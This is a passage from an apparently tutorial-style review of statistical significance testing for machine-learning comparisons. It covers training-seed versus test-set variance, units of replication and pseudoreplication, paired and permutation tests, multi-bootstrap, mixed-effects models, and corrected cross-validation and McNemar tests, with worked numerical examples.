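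Metric noise can also exceed training-seed variance when scores are near zero. If no training run learns to separate the factors, every seed gives a score near zero, so training contributes little and most of the variance comes from noise in the metric.

The same can happen when the models are very similar. In *NoiseRater* (2026), an image-generation study, every run started from the same partly trained model, and only the last stage of training used new seeds. The SD between runs was 0.02 to 0.13 FID, with scores around 60. If drawing new images changed these scores by 0.4%, as it did for the other generator, that alone would give an SD of about 0.24. The runs may have reused the same random numbers to generate their images, or the noise may have been smaller here. Either way, this small spread is weak evidence of how much scores vary when models are trained from scratch.

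### Test-set noise in classifier accuracy

Even a large spread between seeds may not reflect real differences in quality. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of agents trained to act on small grid maps, separates three parts of the variance between training seeds. For n maps, each played once,

variance between seeds = σ²_seed + σ²_seed×map / n + σ²_noise / n

The first part reflects seeds that are better overall, the second reflects how each seed happens to suit some maps better than others, and the third is rerun noise. The study uses the term "noise share" for the third part's share of the total. Rerunning the evaluation on the same maps reduces only the third part, so the second can easily be mistaken for a real difference between seeds.

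Jordan (2024), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, argues that for standard image classifiers nearly all the variance between seeds is of the second kind, with test images in place of maps. He trained a network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes and 10,000 test images. Average accuracy was 94.42%, with an SD of 0.149 percentage points. He then split the test images into two halves. The quarter of networks that scored highest on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so their advantage was almost entirely specific to the images in the first half.

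The explanation is that the networks' errors on different images are almost independent. Let εᵢ be the share of trained networks that misclassify image i. The variance of the test error is then

variance = (1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ) + (1/n²) × (sum of the covariances between errors on different images)

If the errors are independent, the covariances are zero and only the first part remains. For the CIFAR-10 networks, Jordan found that this part predicts an SD of 0.145, close to the observed 0.149. The first part shrinks as the test set grows, but the average covariance does not, and it equals the variance in accuracy over the whole population of images. Subtracting the first part from the observed variance and multiplying by n/(n − 1) therefore estimates this true variance. Here, 0.149² − 0.145² is about 0.0012, which gives a true SD of roughly 0.03 points.

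Jordan also proves that some test-set variance is unavoidable in two-class problems if the networks are calibrated as a group, meaning that about 35% of the images that 35% of the networks assign to a class belong to that class. If the true variance is also negligible, the test-set variance equals the error rate divided by 2n, where n is the number of test images. This estimate requires only one trained network, and it matched the observed SDs of 511 two-class tasks almost perfectly.

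On this evidence, training many classifiers and keeping the one with the best test score gains almost nothing on new images. But the result depends on how the networks were trained, as Jordan's estimates show:

| Training | SD on the test set (points) | Estimated true SD (points) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 64 passes through the data | 0.149 | 0.033 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 passes | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| BERT-base, a small language model, fine-tuned on sentence pairs | 0.80 | 0.21 |
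| BERT-large, fine-tuned on the same task | 2.24 | 2.08 |

The true variance was also at least six times as large on image sets that differed systematically from the training data.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) suggests another exception. It describes fine-tuning a language model several times, changing only the seed, and testing each version on the same 1,000 questions without randomly sampling answers. The paper puts the sampling error for a benchmark of this size at ±3.4 points and reports that training runs varied about twice as much. If both figures are 95% ranges, the SD between runs was about 3.5 points. Independent errors on 1,000 questions could produce an SD of at most √(0.25/1,000), or 1.6 points, so the true SD between runs must have been around 3 points.

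### Why disentanglement scores behave differently

Jordan's argument concerns luck with a fixed set of test images. Locatello and colleagues instead drew fresh samples from the full range of factor combinations for every score, so luck with particular images appears as rerun noise. Tokui and Sato, who also worked with complete datasets, measured this noise and found it much smaller than the differences between seeds, so those differences must be mostly real.

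The same experiment on Jordan's classifiers would give the opposite order. If a fixed network with 94.42% accuracy were tested on fresh sets of 10,000 images, its measured accuracy would have an SD of 0.23 points, about seven times the true SD between seeds.

The independence assumption fails for disentanglement because one training run affects all the trials of a metric. Suppose half the seeds produce models that separate all five factors and score 1.0 on Z-min Variance, while the other half produce models that always miss the fifth factor and score 0.8. The SD between seeds is 0.1. With 5,000 votes, 1,000 of them on the fifth factor, if errors were independent, the SD would be √(1,000 × 0.25) / 5,000 = 0.003. Adding votes would reduce this predicted SD, but the actual SD would stay at 0.1.

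Training also places weaker constraints on how the code is arranged. Locatello and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions about the models and data, any disentangled representation with independent dimensions has infinitely many fully entangled counterparts that fit the same images equally well. The images alone therefore provide no basis for selecting one over another, whereas a classifier's objective directly rewards correct labels. The theorem makes large differences in disentanglement between seeds unsurprising, although it does not predict their size in practice.

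Jordan's argument should apply better to metrics that use the whole code. Rotating a code can change its MIG completely, but a linear classifier can still recover the factors just as well. Explicitness scores should therefore vary less across seeds than modularity or compactness scores. Test-set luck also matters more when the evaluation pool is small and fixed, such as a few hundred labelled photographs.

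Jordan's split-half test can check this for any metric without further training. The test divides the evaluation pool in two, scores every seed's model on both halves, and computes the correlation between the two sets of scores. All images of the same person or object should go into the same half. A correlation near 1 means that the seeds really differ, and one near 0 means that the differences come mostly from the choice of data or from rerun noise. The covariance between the two sets of scores directly estimates the true variance between seeds. The test is crude with eight seeds, because the correlation must exceed 0.71 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, compared with 0.28 for 50 seeds.

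## Choosing a significance test that matches the claim

Two scores can differ because of variation across metric reruns, evaluation pools or training seeds. A significance test compares the observed gap with the gaps that chance alone would produce, so its result depends on which of these sources count as chance. Researchers should decide this based on the claim before they run a test.

Every test starts from a null hypothesis, usually that the true difference is zero. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis and the test's other assumptions hold. A p-value of 0.03 means that two equally good representations would show a gap at least this large in 3% of repeated experiments, not that there is a 3% chance they are equally good. By convention, researchers call a result significant when p is below 0.05.

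A 95% confidence interval is a range of plausible values for the true difference. If we repeated the experiment many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of them would contain the true difference. In the t-tests below, the interval excludes zero exactly when p is below 0.05. The interval also shows how large the difference could be, which a p-value does not.

Both definitions depend on what "repeating the experiment" means. With a stochastic metric, it could mean running the metric again, collecting new data or retraining the models. The same scores give a different p-value in each case.

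### Three claims and their units

Suppose a model trained with method A scores higher than a model trained with method B. Someone might want to claim any of the following:

- These two trained representations differ on this evaluation pool. The unit of replication is the metric rerun.
- These two trained representations differ on new data of the same kind. The unit is the data item, or a cluster of related items, such as all photographs of one person.
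- Method A beats method B. The unit is the training seed.

*The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky et al., 2021) calls a single trained model an artifact and the recipe used to train it a procedure. The first two claims are about artifacts and the last is about procedures.

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends finding the level at which an experiment independently redraws its conditions. Counting anything below that level as a separate observation is pseudoreplication, so measurements within one run count as one unit, however many there are.

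*Natural State-Prediction Accuracy can Hide Weak Controlled Responsiveness in VLA Readouts* (2026), a study of robot-control models, makes a claim about new data. It uses independent starting situations as its units, so repeats within a situation don't increase the sample size. Its intervals apply only to the models already trained. *Conditioned Direct Feedback Alignment* (2026), a study of an alternative way to train neural networks, compares methods. In its original experiments on two image datasets, it averages three inner repeats for each training seed and counts the average as one unit.

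If the pool contains the whole population, as it can with 3D Shapes, a claim about the pool is also a claim about new data. A test of whether a method is better on datasets in general would need to treat each dataset as one unit, and most papers use only a few datasets.

### Enough reruns make any gap significant

Suppose two trained encoders differ by 0.01 and the metric has a rerun SD of σ_metric = 0.02. After R reruns of each, the test statistic is the gap divided by its standard error:

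t = 0.01 / (0.02 × √(2/R))

The last column of the table gives the chance that a test on reruns of one model from each method will find a significant difference when the methods behind the encoders are equally good. It assumes that scores vary across training seeds with an SD of σ_train = 0.08.

| Reruns of each encoder | SE of the gap | t for a gap of 0.01 | p | Chance of p < 0.05 for equal methods |
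|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0089 | 1.1 | 0.28 | 87% |
| 100 | 0.0028 | 3.5 | 0.0005 | 96% |
| 1,000 | 0.0009 | 11.2 | far below 0.0001 | 99% |

The t of 3.5 is valid evidence that these two encoders have different expected scores on this pool. But two separately trained models almost never have exactly the same expected score, so with enough reruns the test will nearly always detect a difference. Bouthillier and colleagues make the general point that a large enough sample can make any difference significant, however small.

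The t of 3.5 is meaningless for the claim about the methods. Even when the methods are equal, the gap between two single trained models has an SD of 0.08 × √2 = 0.11, so a gap of at least 0.01 would appear 93% of the time. No test can fix this, because one model per method gives no information about σ_train. Detecting a true difference of 0.01 between the methods with 80% probability would take about 1,000 seeds per method, and detecting a true difference of 0.05 would take about 40.

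Testing on many data items has the same limitation. Wang compared language models that differed only in their training seed, using a test over benchmark questions. If the models were equally good, about 5% of pairs should have differed significantly. More did on the nq benchmark, and fewer did on HellaSwag. The significant differences on nq may well be real differences between models, but they cannot be attributed to the training method, which was the same for every model.

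Pseudoreplication can also change published conclusions. *Minimal Superior Penalties* (2026), a study of scoring rules for classifiers, deliberately reports one comparison with and without this error. Its 90 pairs of scores include two readings of every trained run, and treating them all as independent overstates the effective sample size about tenfold. The difference in scores is significant when the test treats all 90 pairs as independent, but not when it uses the proper units.

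*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) warns that counting repeated answers to one prompt as independent shrinks the standard error by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of repeats. The error shrinks this much only when the repeats are nearly identical. If each prompt has m repeats with correlation ρ, the standard error is too small by a factor of √[1 + (m − 1)ρ]. One of the paper's measurements has 195 rows from 75 prompts, or 2.6 rows per prompt, so the factor is 1.6 if ρ = 1 and 1.3 if ρ = 0.5.

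### Welch's test, the paired test and permutation

To compare methods, we first average the scores from all evaluation reruns of each trained model, so that every training seed contributes one number. Suppose method B trains six models, each from a different seed, and method A gives each of those models a short extra stage of training. Each method then has six averages.

| Seed | Method A | Method B | Difference |
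|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.01 |
| 6 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.04 |
| Mean | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.03 |
| SD | 0.072 | 0.066 | 0.015 |

Welch's t-test treats the two columns as unrelated and allows them to have different SDs:

t = (mean of A − mean of B) / √(SD²_A/n_A + SD²_B/n_B)

Here the standard error is 0.040 and t is 0.75. Statistical software calculates about 10 degrees of freedom and gives p = 0.47. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.06 to 0.12. If we had entered ten reruns of each model as 60 independent scores per method instead of averaging them, t would have been about 2.5, which looks significant.

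The paired t-test uses only the column of differences:

t = mean difference / (SD of the differences / √n)

The standard error is now 0.015/√6 = 0.0063, so t is 4.7 with five degrees of freedom and p is about 0.005. The interval runs from 0.014 to 0.046. Pairing is appropriate here because each method A model started from a particular method B model, and good starting models led to good final models. If A and B had different architectures, using seed 3 for both would probably not make their results related. Pairing would then lose about half the degrees of freedom with no benefit.

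A permutation test replaces the t distribution with a direct count. If the methods are equivalent, the labels "A" and "B" within each pair are arbitrary, so each difference could equally well have had the opposite sign. For paired data, we:

1. calculate the mean difference, which is 0.03;
2. flip the signs of the six differences in every possible way, which gives 2⁶ = 64 patterns;
3. count the patterns whose mean is at least as far from zero as 0.03.

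Only the original pattern and its mirror image qualify, so p = 2/64 = 0.031. This is higher than the t-test's p-value because the permutation test does not assume a normal distribution and, with six pairs, cannot give a p-value below 0.031. With five pairs the minimum is 0.0625, so the test cannot reach the 5% level.

For unpaired data, we reassign the scores to two groups in every possible way. With three seeds per method, there are only 20 assignments, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.10. Four seeds per method give 70 assignments and lower that minimum to 0.029. With more seeds, a few thousand random reassignments are enough to estimate the p-value.

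A permutation test can also assess a claim about new data by swapping the two models' results on individual items, but only if the metric is an average over items. It makes no sense to swap individual images' codes between two representations and recompute the mutual information gap, because dimension 1 in one representation is unrelated to dimension 1 in the other.

### Giving both representations the same draws

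Pairing also works for the metric's own random draws. If we score representations A and B on the same subsets and splits, the variance of the difference is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

The covariance between the two scores is positive when draws that are hard for one representation are also hard for the other. If both scores have the same SD and a correlation of ρ, sharing the draws multiplies the standard error of the difference by √(1 − ρ).

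Suppose representations A and B get 80% and 79% of 800 votes right on Z-min Variance, and their vote tables are fixed. If the subsets are drawn separately for each representation, the standard error of the difference is 0.020. If both vote on the same 800 subsets, and only A is right on 4% of them and only B on 3%, the variance per vote is 0.04 + 0.03 − 0.01² = 0.0699, and the standard error is √(0.0699/800) = 0.009. Getting the same precision with separate draws would take 4.7 times as many votes.

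Sharing draws can also increase the standard error. If A always misses one of five equally common factors and B always misses a different one, each scores 0.8. A run that draws A's weak factor often is likely to draw B's less often, so the covariance is negative and sharing the draws makes the standard error 12% larger. Testing the factors in rotation, as described earlier, would remove this noise.

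As Carbonneau and colleagues describe the intervention-based metrics, the subsets depend on the factor values and not on the codes, so we can list the image indices once and use the list for both representations. We can do the same with the training, validation and test splits for DCI. A stored list is safer than a shared random seed, because two runs with the same seed stop drawing the same samples once one uses more random numbers than the other. A random forest's choices of code dimensions cannot be meaningfully shared between representations.

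Each rerun should use a new list. The differences from R reruns are then compared using a paired t-test with R − 1 degrees of freedom. This makes the comparison of the two representations on this pool more precise, but it hardly helps to compare methods when scores vary much more between training seeds than between reruns.

### Gains from pairing on language-model benchmarks

Wang's December 2025 study measured these gains for language models that answer the same questions. Pairing by question doesn't remove the noise from randomly sampled answers, so the study also averaged several answers per question. The table gives the approximate accuracy gap needed for p < 0.05 between typical models that score about 50% on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems.

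| Analysis | Gap needed (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 11 |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 8 |
| Paired, one answer per question | 8 |
| Paired, averaged answers | 2 to 4 |

Combining the two steps helps much more than either alone, because each step addresses only one of the two sources of noise. With the unpaired confidence intervals that many reports give, a real lead of five points would usually go undetected.

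For the two training runs on SWE-bench Verified mentioned earlier, an unpaired analysis found no meaningful difference. Pairing by task gave a z-score (the gap divided by its standard error) of 1.7, just short of the 1.96 needed for significance. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5. Averaging changes the claim slightly, since it now covers a stretch of training instead of one model. With a single training run on each side, the result is also weak evidence about whether the better run's recipe would do better again.

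For metrics that mark each item right or wrong, there is a quick version of the paired test. If A alone is right on W_A items and B alone on W_B items, then approximately

z = (W_A − W_B) / √(W_A + W_B)

If one model alone gets 60 questions right and the other alone gets 40 right, the sign test gives z = (60 − 40)/√(60 + 40) = 20/10 = 2.0. Questions that both models get right or both get wrong do not affect z. Wang shows that this test, the bootstrap over questions and the direct variance formula give practically the same answer.

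Wang also points out a drawback. If one model is 60% accurate on every question and another is 61% accurate, enough answers per question will make the difference statistically significant. Researchers therefore need a separate standard for how large a difference must be to matter.

### Resampling seeds and data together

A researcher may want to claim that method A beats method B on new data as well as with new seeds. Both then count as units. The random-effects model in *Memory or a Clock?*, with data items in place of its maps, implies that the mean over S seeds, N items and R reruns has the variance

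Var(mean) = σ²_seed/S + σ²_item/N + σ²_seed×item/(SN) + σ²_noise/(SNR)

More seeds do not reduce the second term, and more items do not reduce the first. Testing both methods on the same items cancels the effect of the items' general difficulty, as before, but not the effect of an item being relatively easier for one method.

Sellam and colleagues' multi-bootstrap estimates the combined uncertainty without fitting this model:

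1. Draw S seeds at random from the S available, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Draw N data items from the N available in the same way.
3. Score each drawn model on the drawn items, and average over the models.
4. Do this for both methods and record the difference.
5. Repeat about 1,000 times.

Both methods use the same drawn items. They also share the drawn seeds if the models form pairs; otherwise, each method's seeds are drawn separately. The middle 95% of the recorded differences gives a confidence interval. The share of differences with the opposite sign to the observed difference gives a one-sided p-value, which tests only whether the apparent winner is better. If each seed has several inner repeats, the procedure averages them first.

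One demonstration of the procedure used 25 versions of BERT, each trained from its own seed. It measured the correlation between each model's gender bias for 60 occupations and the real share of women in those occupations. For the ordinary models, this correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 depending on the seed, so comparing one model before a change in training with one after it could have suggested that bias rose or fell. Training each model a little longer on text with swapped pronouns lowered the average correlation from 0.42 to 0.26, with a paired p-value of 0.001.

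A follow-up test of whether such text works even better when used from the start of training required 25 entirely new models and an unpaired analysis.

| What the bootstrap resampled | Change in the correlation | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds only | −0.070 | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | −0.067 | 0.053 |
| Both | −0.064 | 0.132 |

The p-values imply a standard error of about 0.03 from seeds alone, 0.04 from occupations alone and 0.06 from both. Resampling only the seeds would therefore have shown a clear improvement. That result would hold for these 60 occupations, but the evidence that it extends to others is weak.

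Sometimes a new method is compared with a single published model. One model isn't enough to estimate how much results from its method vary, so Sellam and colleagues recommend reporting where the published model's score falls within the distribution of scores for the new method.

The proof that the multi-bootstrap works assumes many seeds, many items and a metric that averages over items, although Sellam and colleagues expect it to extend to many other metrics. With five seeds, the bootstrap makes the seed part of the standard error about 11% too small. If a metric involves training a predictor, resampling can also put copies of one image in both the training and test data, so it is safer to split the data first and resample within each part. Any bootstrap is poorly suited to scores based on a sample maximum, such as the Interventional Robustness Score.

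### Mixed-effects models

A mixed-effects model handles several sources of variation in one regression. Fixed effects are the differences we want to estimate, such as the gap between two methods. Random effects are deviations that we treat as draws from a larger population, such as the difficulty of each test item. Hagmann, Meier and Riezler (2023), in *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research*, test a difference by fitting two models to the scores:

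score = overall mean + item effect + residual

score = overall mean + method effect + item effect + residual

A likelihood-ratio test then measures how much better the second model fits. If adding the method effect makes the observed scores much more probable, the test rejects the null hypothesis of no difference. The item effect pairs the methods' scores on each item, as a paired t-test does. Researchers can also add item properties, such as how hard a text is to read, and test whether a method's advantage depends on them.

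One example is a published method for fine-tuning a language model to summarise news articles. The best version of the new method beat the best baseline by 44.72 to 44.15 on Rouge-1, which measures word overlap with a human summary. Across all 30 combinations of the published settings and five seeds, the baseline won by 44.15 to 41.06. Both differences had p-values below 0.0001. The new method's advantage therefore depended on finding the right setting.

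These p-values do not apply to new seeds or settings, because the regressions above include a random effect for articles but none for seeds or settings. In the same paper's table of variance components, the seed accounts for only 0.7% of the variance, which Hagmann and colleagues call negligible. But a seed affects all the articles together, so its effect does not average out over them. That 0.7% corresponds to an SD of about 1.1 Rouge points between seeds, twice the winning margin of 0.57.

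The setting with the largest effect, a regularisation strength, took only three values. These were chosen deliberately, so the reversal is a finding about those three values. If they had been drawn at random from a wider range, the variation among them alone would give the new method's average a standard error of about 2.9 points, nearly as large as the baseline's lead of 3.1.

A related mistake is to let average scores differ between seeds but assume that the gap between methods is the same for every seed. Suppose five paired seeds have 20 reruns per model, the rerun SD is 0.02, and the advantage of A over B varies between seeds with an SD of 0.03. The correct standard error of the average advantage is 0.014. A mixed model without a random slope, the term that lets the advantage vary, gives about 0.0035 because it treats the reruns, rather than the seeds, as independent units. *A validity-guided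 workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends adding such slopes when a condition varies within sessions or items, unless the model then fails to fit.

For separately trained models scored on shared items, a suitable model in the notation of lme4, a package for the R language, is

score ~ method + (1 | trained_model) + (1 + method | item)

Each trained model needs its own label, so that seed 3 of method A and seed 3 of method B do not count as the same model.

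A mixed model cannot make up for having too few data splits. *The Role of Feature Interactions in Graph-based Tabular Deep Learning* (2025) ran ten seeds on each split and added a random effect for the split, to avoid losing power by averaging. But it had only four splits at the smallest training size and one at the largest, and one split gives no information about how results vary between splits.

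When the number of runs is equal throughout, a mixed model often gives the same answer as a t-test on averages. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) shows that the usual paired comparison of two language models is a special case of a mixed model. The paper's first attempt at a mixed model also shows that the conclusions depend on specifying the random effects correctly. For two methods with a few seeds each, a t-test on per-seed averages is easier to check. Mixed models are more useful when runs are missing, when there are many methods, or when the advantage may depend on the data.

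### Fixing seeds and sharing them

Hagmann and colleagues object to the common practice of fixing every seed to make results exactly reproducible. Some randomness remains anyway, because parallel processors can add numbers in a different order each time. More importantly, an exactly repeatable experiment supports conclusions only about one training configuration on one test set, and it hides whether a setting works well on some kinds of data and badly on others. They would rather allow this variation and measure it. Wang adds that fixing the seed is brittle because it removes noise only for exactly the same model.

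Bouthillier and colleagues supply a statistical reason. If k scores share something fixed, such as one data split, they have a correlation of ρ. With v as the variance of a single score, the variance of their mean is

v/k + ρv(k − 1)/k

The mean of k scores with pairwise correlation ρ is never more precise than the mean of 1/ρ independent scores, however large k is. In one set of experiments, when researchers varied only the starting weights, the mean was never more precise than that of two fully independent runs, however many models they trained. When they varied every source of variation except the hyperparameter search, the limit was between 2 and 100 independent runs, depending on the task.

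These arguments apply to reusing one draw in every repetition, not to giving both methods the same draw and changing it between repetitions. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, analyses the latter design for training seeds. With n pairs, sharing the seeds lowers the variance of the estimated difference by 2Cov(A, B)/n without changing its expected value.

The test case was a simulated economy in which a government learns a tax policy, with or without a universal basic income. Over 22 shared seeds, outcomes with and without basic income were correlated at 0.68 to 0.99. In one set of runs, basic income lowered a measure of wealth inequality by 0.039, with a paired 95% interval of −0.052 to −0.027. Treating the same 44 runs as independent gave an interval of −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero.

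Such high correlations may not carry over to representation learning. In this simulation, the seed seems to determine which of a few broad policies the government settles on, and adding a basic income changes that policy only a little. Results from two settings of one autoencoder with the same starting weights might be similarly correlated, but results from two different architectures probably would not be. Sharma also notes that pairing does not help at zero correlation and reduces precision if the correlation is negative. Researchers can compute the correlation across their own pairs, preferably in a pilot, so that they do not choose between the paired and unpaired tests by looking at the p-values.

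Two representations can share random draws within each run even if the draws vary between runs. Evaluating both with the same ten seeds gives ten differences for a paired test, whereas a single shared seed gives one difference and no estimate of its uncertainty.

### From claim to test

The tests below assume independent units. Overlapping data splits and large numbers of comparisons need further corrections.

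| Claim | Unit of replication | Test | What does not add units |
|---|---|---|---|
| These two representations differ on this pool | Metric rerun | Shared draws: paired t-test or sign-flip permutation on the rerun differences. Separate draws: Welch's t-test | Votes or items within a rerun |
| These two representations differ on new data | Data item, or cluster of related items | Metric averages over items: paired t-test or permutation on the item differences. Other metrics: bootstrap the items and recompute both scores, if the metric suits it | Metric reruns, repeated answers to one item |
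| Method A beats method B on this pool | Training seed | Average the reruns of each model, then Welch's t-test. Paired models: paired t-test or sign-flip permutation | Metric reruns, data items, checkpoints of one run |
| Method A beats method B on new data too | Training seed and data item | Multi-bootstrap over both, or a mixed-effects model with random effects for both | Metric reruns |

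## How significance tests perform in simulation studies

A test that suits the claim being made can still mislead if its assumptions about the scores are wrong. The false-positive rate and power describe how well a test works. The false-positive rate is how often the test finds a difference when there is none, and it should be 5% with a threshold of p < 0.05. Power is how often the test detects a real difference of a given size.

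Simulation studies measure a test's false-positive rate and power by repeating a comparison whose answer the researchers already know. They measure the false-positive rate by comparing two equally good methods, such as one method under two names, and counting how often the test finds a difference. They measure power the same way, but with a built-in difference of known size. With 1,000 repetitions, a true rate of 5% produces measured rates with an SD of 0.7 percentage points. A measured false-positive rate of 6% is therefore consistent with a true rate of 5%, but a rate of 20% shows that the test does not suit the task.

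### Overlapping data splits

In *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, Dietterich (1998) examined the resampled t-test, then the most popular test in machine learning. To compare two algorithms, a researcher splits a dataset at random many times, each time training both algorithms on two thirds of the data and recording the difference in their error rates on the rest. The researcher then applies a paired t-test to the differences.

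Dietterich simulated two algorithms with the same overall error rate. One made more errors on the first half of the population, and the other made more on the second half. A random dataset rarely contains the two halves in equal shares, so one algorithm usually has a slight advantage on it. That advantage recurs across repeated random train/test splits because they all reuse the same dataset, but the t-test treats the splits as independent. The false-positive rate was far above 5% and rose with the number of splits. Dietterich concluded that nobody should use the t-test on repeated random splits.

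In k-fold cross-validation, each data point is in the test set exactly once, so only the training sets overlap. Dietterich ran a t-test on the fold results of two real algorithms, after handicapping one of them until they performed equally well. The false-positive rate was up to twice the target.

An obvious remedy would be to estimate the variance of the cross-validation average correctly. Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, proved that no formula based on the errors from one cross-validation has the right average for every distribution of data. With n data points in test blocks of m points, the variance is

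Var = σ²/n + (m − 1)ω/n + (n − m)γ/n

Here σ² is the variance of the error on a single point, ω is the covariance between errors in the same block, and γ is the covariance between errors in different blocks. Only average products of errors are useful for an estimate. Their expected values are σ² + μ², ω + μ² and γ + μ², where μ is the mean error. To match the formula, their weights must be 1/n, (m − 1)/n and (n − m)/n. These weights add up to 1, so the estimate contains an unwanted μ², which would disappear only if the weights added up to 0.

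Repeating the cross-validation with new blocks doesn't help, because it reuses the same data. The theorem still allows estimators that work well for particular kinds of data. But in Bengio and Grandvalet's experiments with outliers, the covariances contributed about as much to the variance as σ² did, so an estimate that ignored them would be badly wrong.

Dietterich's own solution was the 5×2 cross-validation test. It splits the data into two halves five times, trains on each half and tests on the other. Each of the five repetitions gives two differences, and sᵢ² is the sum of their squared distances from their mean. The test statistic, which has five degrees of freedom, is

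t = first difference / √(average of the five sᵢ²)

Suppose the five repetitions give the pairs of differences (0.04, 0.02), (0.03, 0.03), (0.01, 0.03), (0.02, 0.04) and (0.03, 0.02). Then t = 0.04/0.0114 = 3.5, which exceeds the threshold of 2.57. If the third repetition had come first, t would have been 0.9. Alpaydin (1999), in *Combined 5 × 2 cv F Test*, noticed that the result can depend on factors that should not affect it, such as the order of the repetitions. His version combines several of the possible t statistics, and in simulations it had fewer false positives and more power than the original test.

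In Dietterich's experiments with real algorithms, his test had an acceptable false-positive rate but modest power. On a letter-recognition task, the tests with acceptable false-positive rates detected the difference in error rates only about a third of the time, even when it was ten percentage points or more.

### The corrected t-test

Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, kept the random splits and corrected the standard error. If the differences from J splits each have variance v and pairwise correlation ρ, the formula for correlated scores in the previous section gives their mean a variance of v[ρ + (1 − ρ)/J]. The squared SD of the J differences has an expected value of only v(1 − ρ), because whatever the splits share does not show up in their spread. Dividing the first expression by the second gives the factor by which to multiply the squared SD:

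1/J + ρ/(1 − ρ)

The correlation is unknown, so Nadeau and Bengio approximated it. They assumed that the error on a test point depends on the point and the size of the training set, but not on which points are in the training set. Then ρ = n_test/(n_test + n_train), and the factor becomes 1/J + n_test/n_train.

For example, ten splits into 80% training and 20% test data give a mean difference of 0.010 with an SD of 0.012.

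| Test | Factor | Standard error | t | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 1/10 = 0.10 | 0.0038 | 2.6 | 0.03 |
| Corrected | 1/10 + 20/80 = 0.35 | 0.0071 | 1.4 | 0.19 |

The factor never falls below 0.25, so with the same mean and SD, even an unlimited number of splits would raise the corrected t to only 1.7.

Nadeau and Bengio drew 500 datasets of 300 examples each and tested at the 10% level. The uncorrected test produced far too many false positives, while the corrected test's false positive rate was close to 10%. Using more than 15 splits added little power.

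The correction is useful when someone refits a probe, a simple predictor such as the one in DCI, on overlapping splits of the same codes to support a claim about new data. For a claim about this pool alone, random splits are independent draws, and the uncorrected t of 2.6 is appropriate. The correction also does not apply to independent training seeds scored on one fixed pool. For the six paired seeds in the previous section, it would needlessly lower t from 4.7 to 3.0. But if each seed also gets its own overlapping data split, the scores are no longer independent and the problem returns.

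Recent results suggest that the corrected test can be too cautious. In *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026) applied it to image classifiers trained on 24 to 640 tissue images. When they compared a classifier with itself, the test found a difference in at most 8% of runs, and in fewer than 3% on average. In 14 comparisons where a much larger benchmark set had shown which classifier was better, the test detected the difference at most 32% of the time, and usually less than 10%. Using more splits did not fix the low detection rate.

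The corrected test may be conservative partly because it assumes too high a correlation. With 20% test data, the assumed correlation is 0.2, which would limit the benefit of averaging to a factor of five. Eve and colleagues found that 20 splits reduced test-set noise as much as a test set up to about 11 times as large would, so the actual correlation in that noise was probably lower. Repeated splits can therefore make an estimate considerably more precise even when the corrected test cannot confirm a difference.

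### One trained model in place of a method

For algorithms that researchers can run only once, Dietterich recommended McNemar's test. It uses the counts W_A and W_B from the previous section, the items that only one of the two models gets right:

χ² = (|W_A − W_B| − 1)² / (W_A + W_B)

McNemar's statistic is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 3.84. It is the square of the z-score that Wang uses for right-or-wrong metrics, except that the −1 makes it slightly stricter. With 60 items against 40, z is 2.0, which is just significant, but McNemar's statistic is 3.61, just below the threshold.

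The false-positive rate of McNemar's test never exceeded 5% in Dietterich's experiments. Reimers and Gurevych (2018), in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, got much worse results from a similar design with neural networks. They trained 100,000 networks for each of seven language tasks, such as finding names in a text, changing only the random seed. They divided the networks between two identical "methods" and tested for differences with a bootstrap over the test data. The table shows how often they found a significant difference on five of the tasks.

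| Task | One network per method | Best of 50 networks per method | 25 networks per method, Welch's t-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events (ACE 2005) | 34.5% | 29.1% | 4.7% |
| German names (CoNLL 2003) | 33.2% | 25.7% | 4.8% |
| English names (CoNLL 2003) | 31.0% | 21.7% | 5.2% |
| Phrases (CoNLL 2000) | 18.4% | 15.8% | 4.6% |
| Events (TempEval 3) | 10.7% | 9.4% | 4.7% |

As in Wang's comparison of models that differed only in their seed, many of the significant differences were probably real, but they cannot be attributed to the methods. With 25 seeds per method and the seed as the unit of analysis, the rate of significant differences was about 5% on all seven tasks.

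The middle column corresponds to the common practice of training many networks and submitting the one that scores best on separate development data. This helps only slightly, because a high development score is partly luck. Across the tasks, the rank correlation between development and test scores ranged from −0.02 to 0.42. For English names, the false-positive rate levelled off after about 40 to 50 networks and was still 21% with 100.

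Dietterich warned that McNemar's test suits only cases where training adds little variation. His test sets were small, so the random choice of test items probably caused more variation than differences between training runs. In the experiments of Reimers and Gurevych, training added much more variation. If the differences in scores are normally distributed, a false-positive rate of 34.5% implies that their variance was about four times what the bootstrap accounted for, and a rate of 10.7% implies about 1.5 times.

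Averaging over n seeds reduces this variation by a factor of about √n. On the ACE events task, 95% of the differences between two single networks were below 4.32 points. This limit fell to 1.93 points for averages over five networks and to 0.97 for averages over 20.

### How often one method beats another

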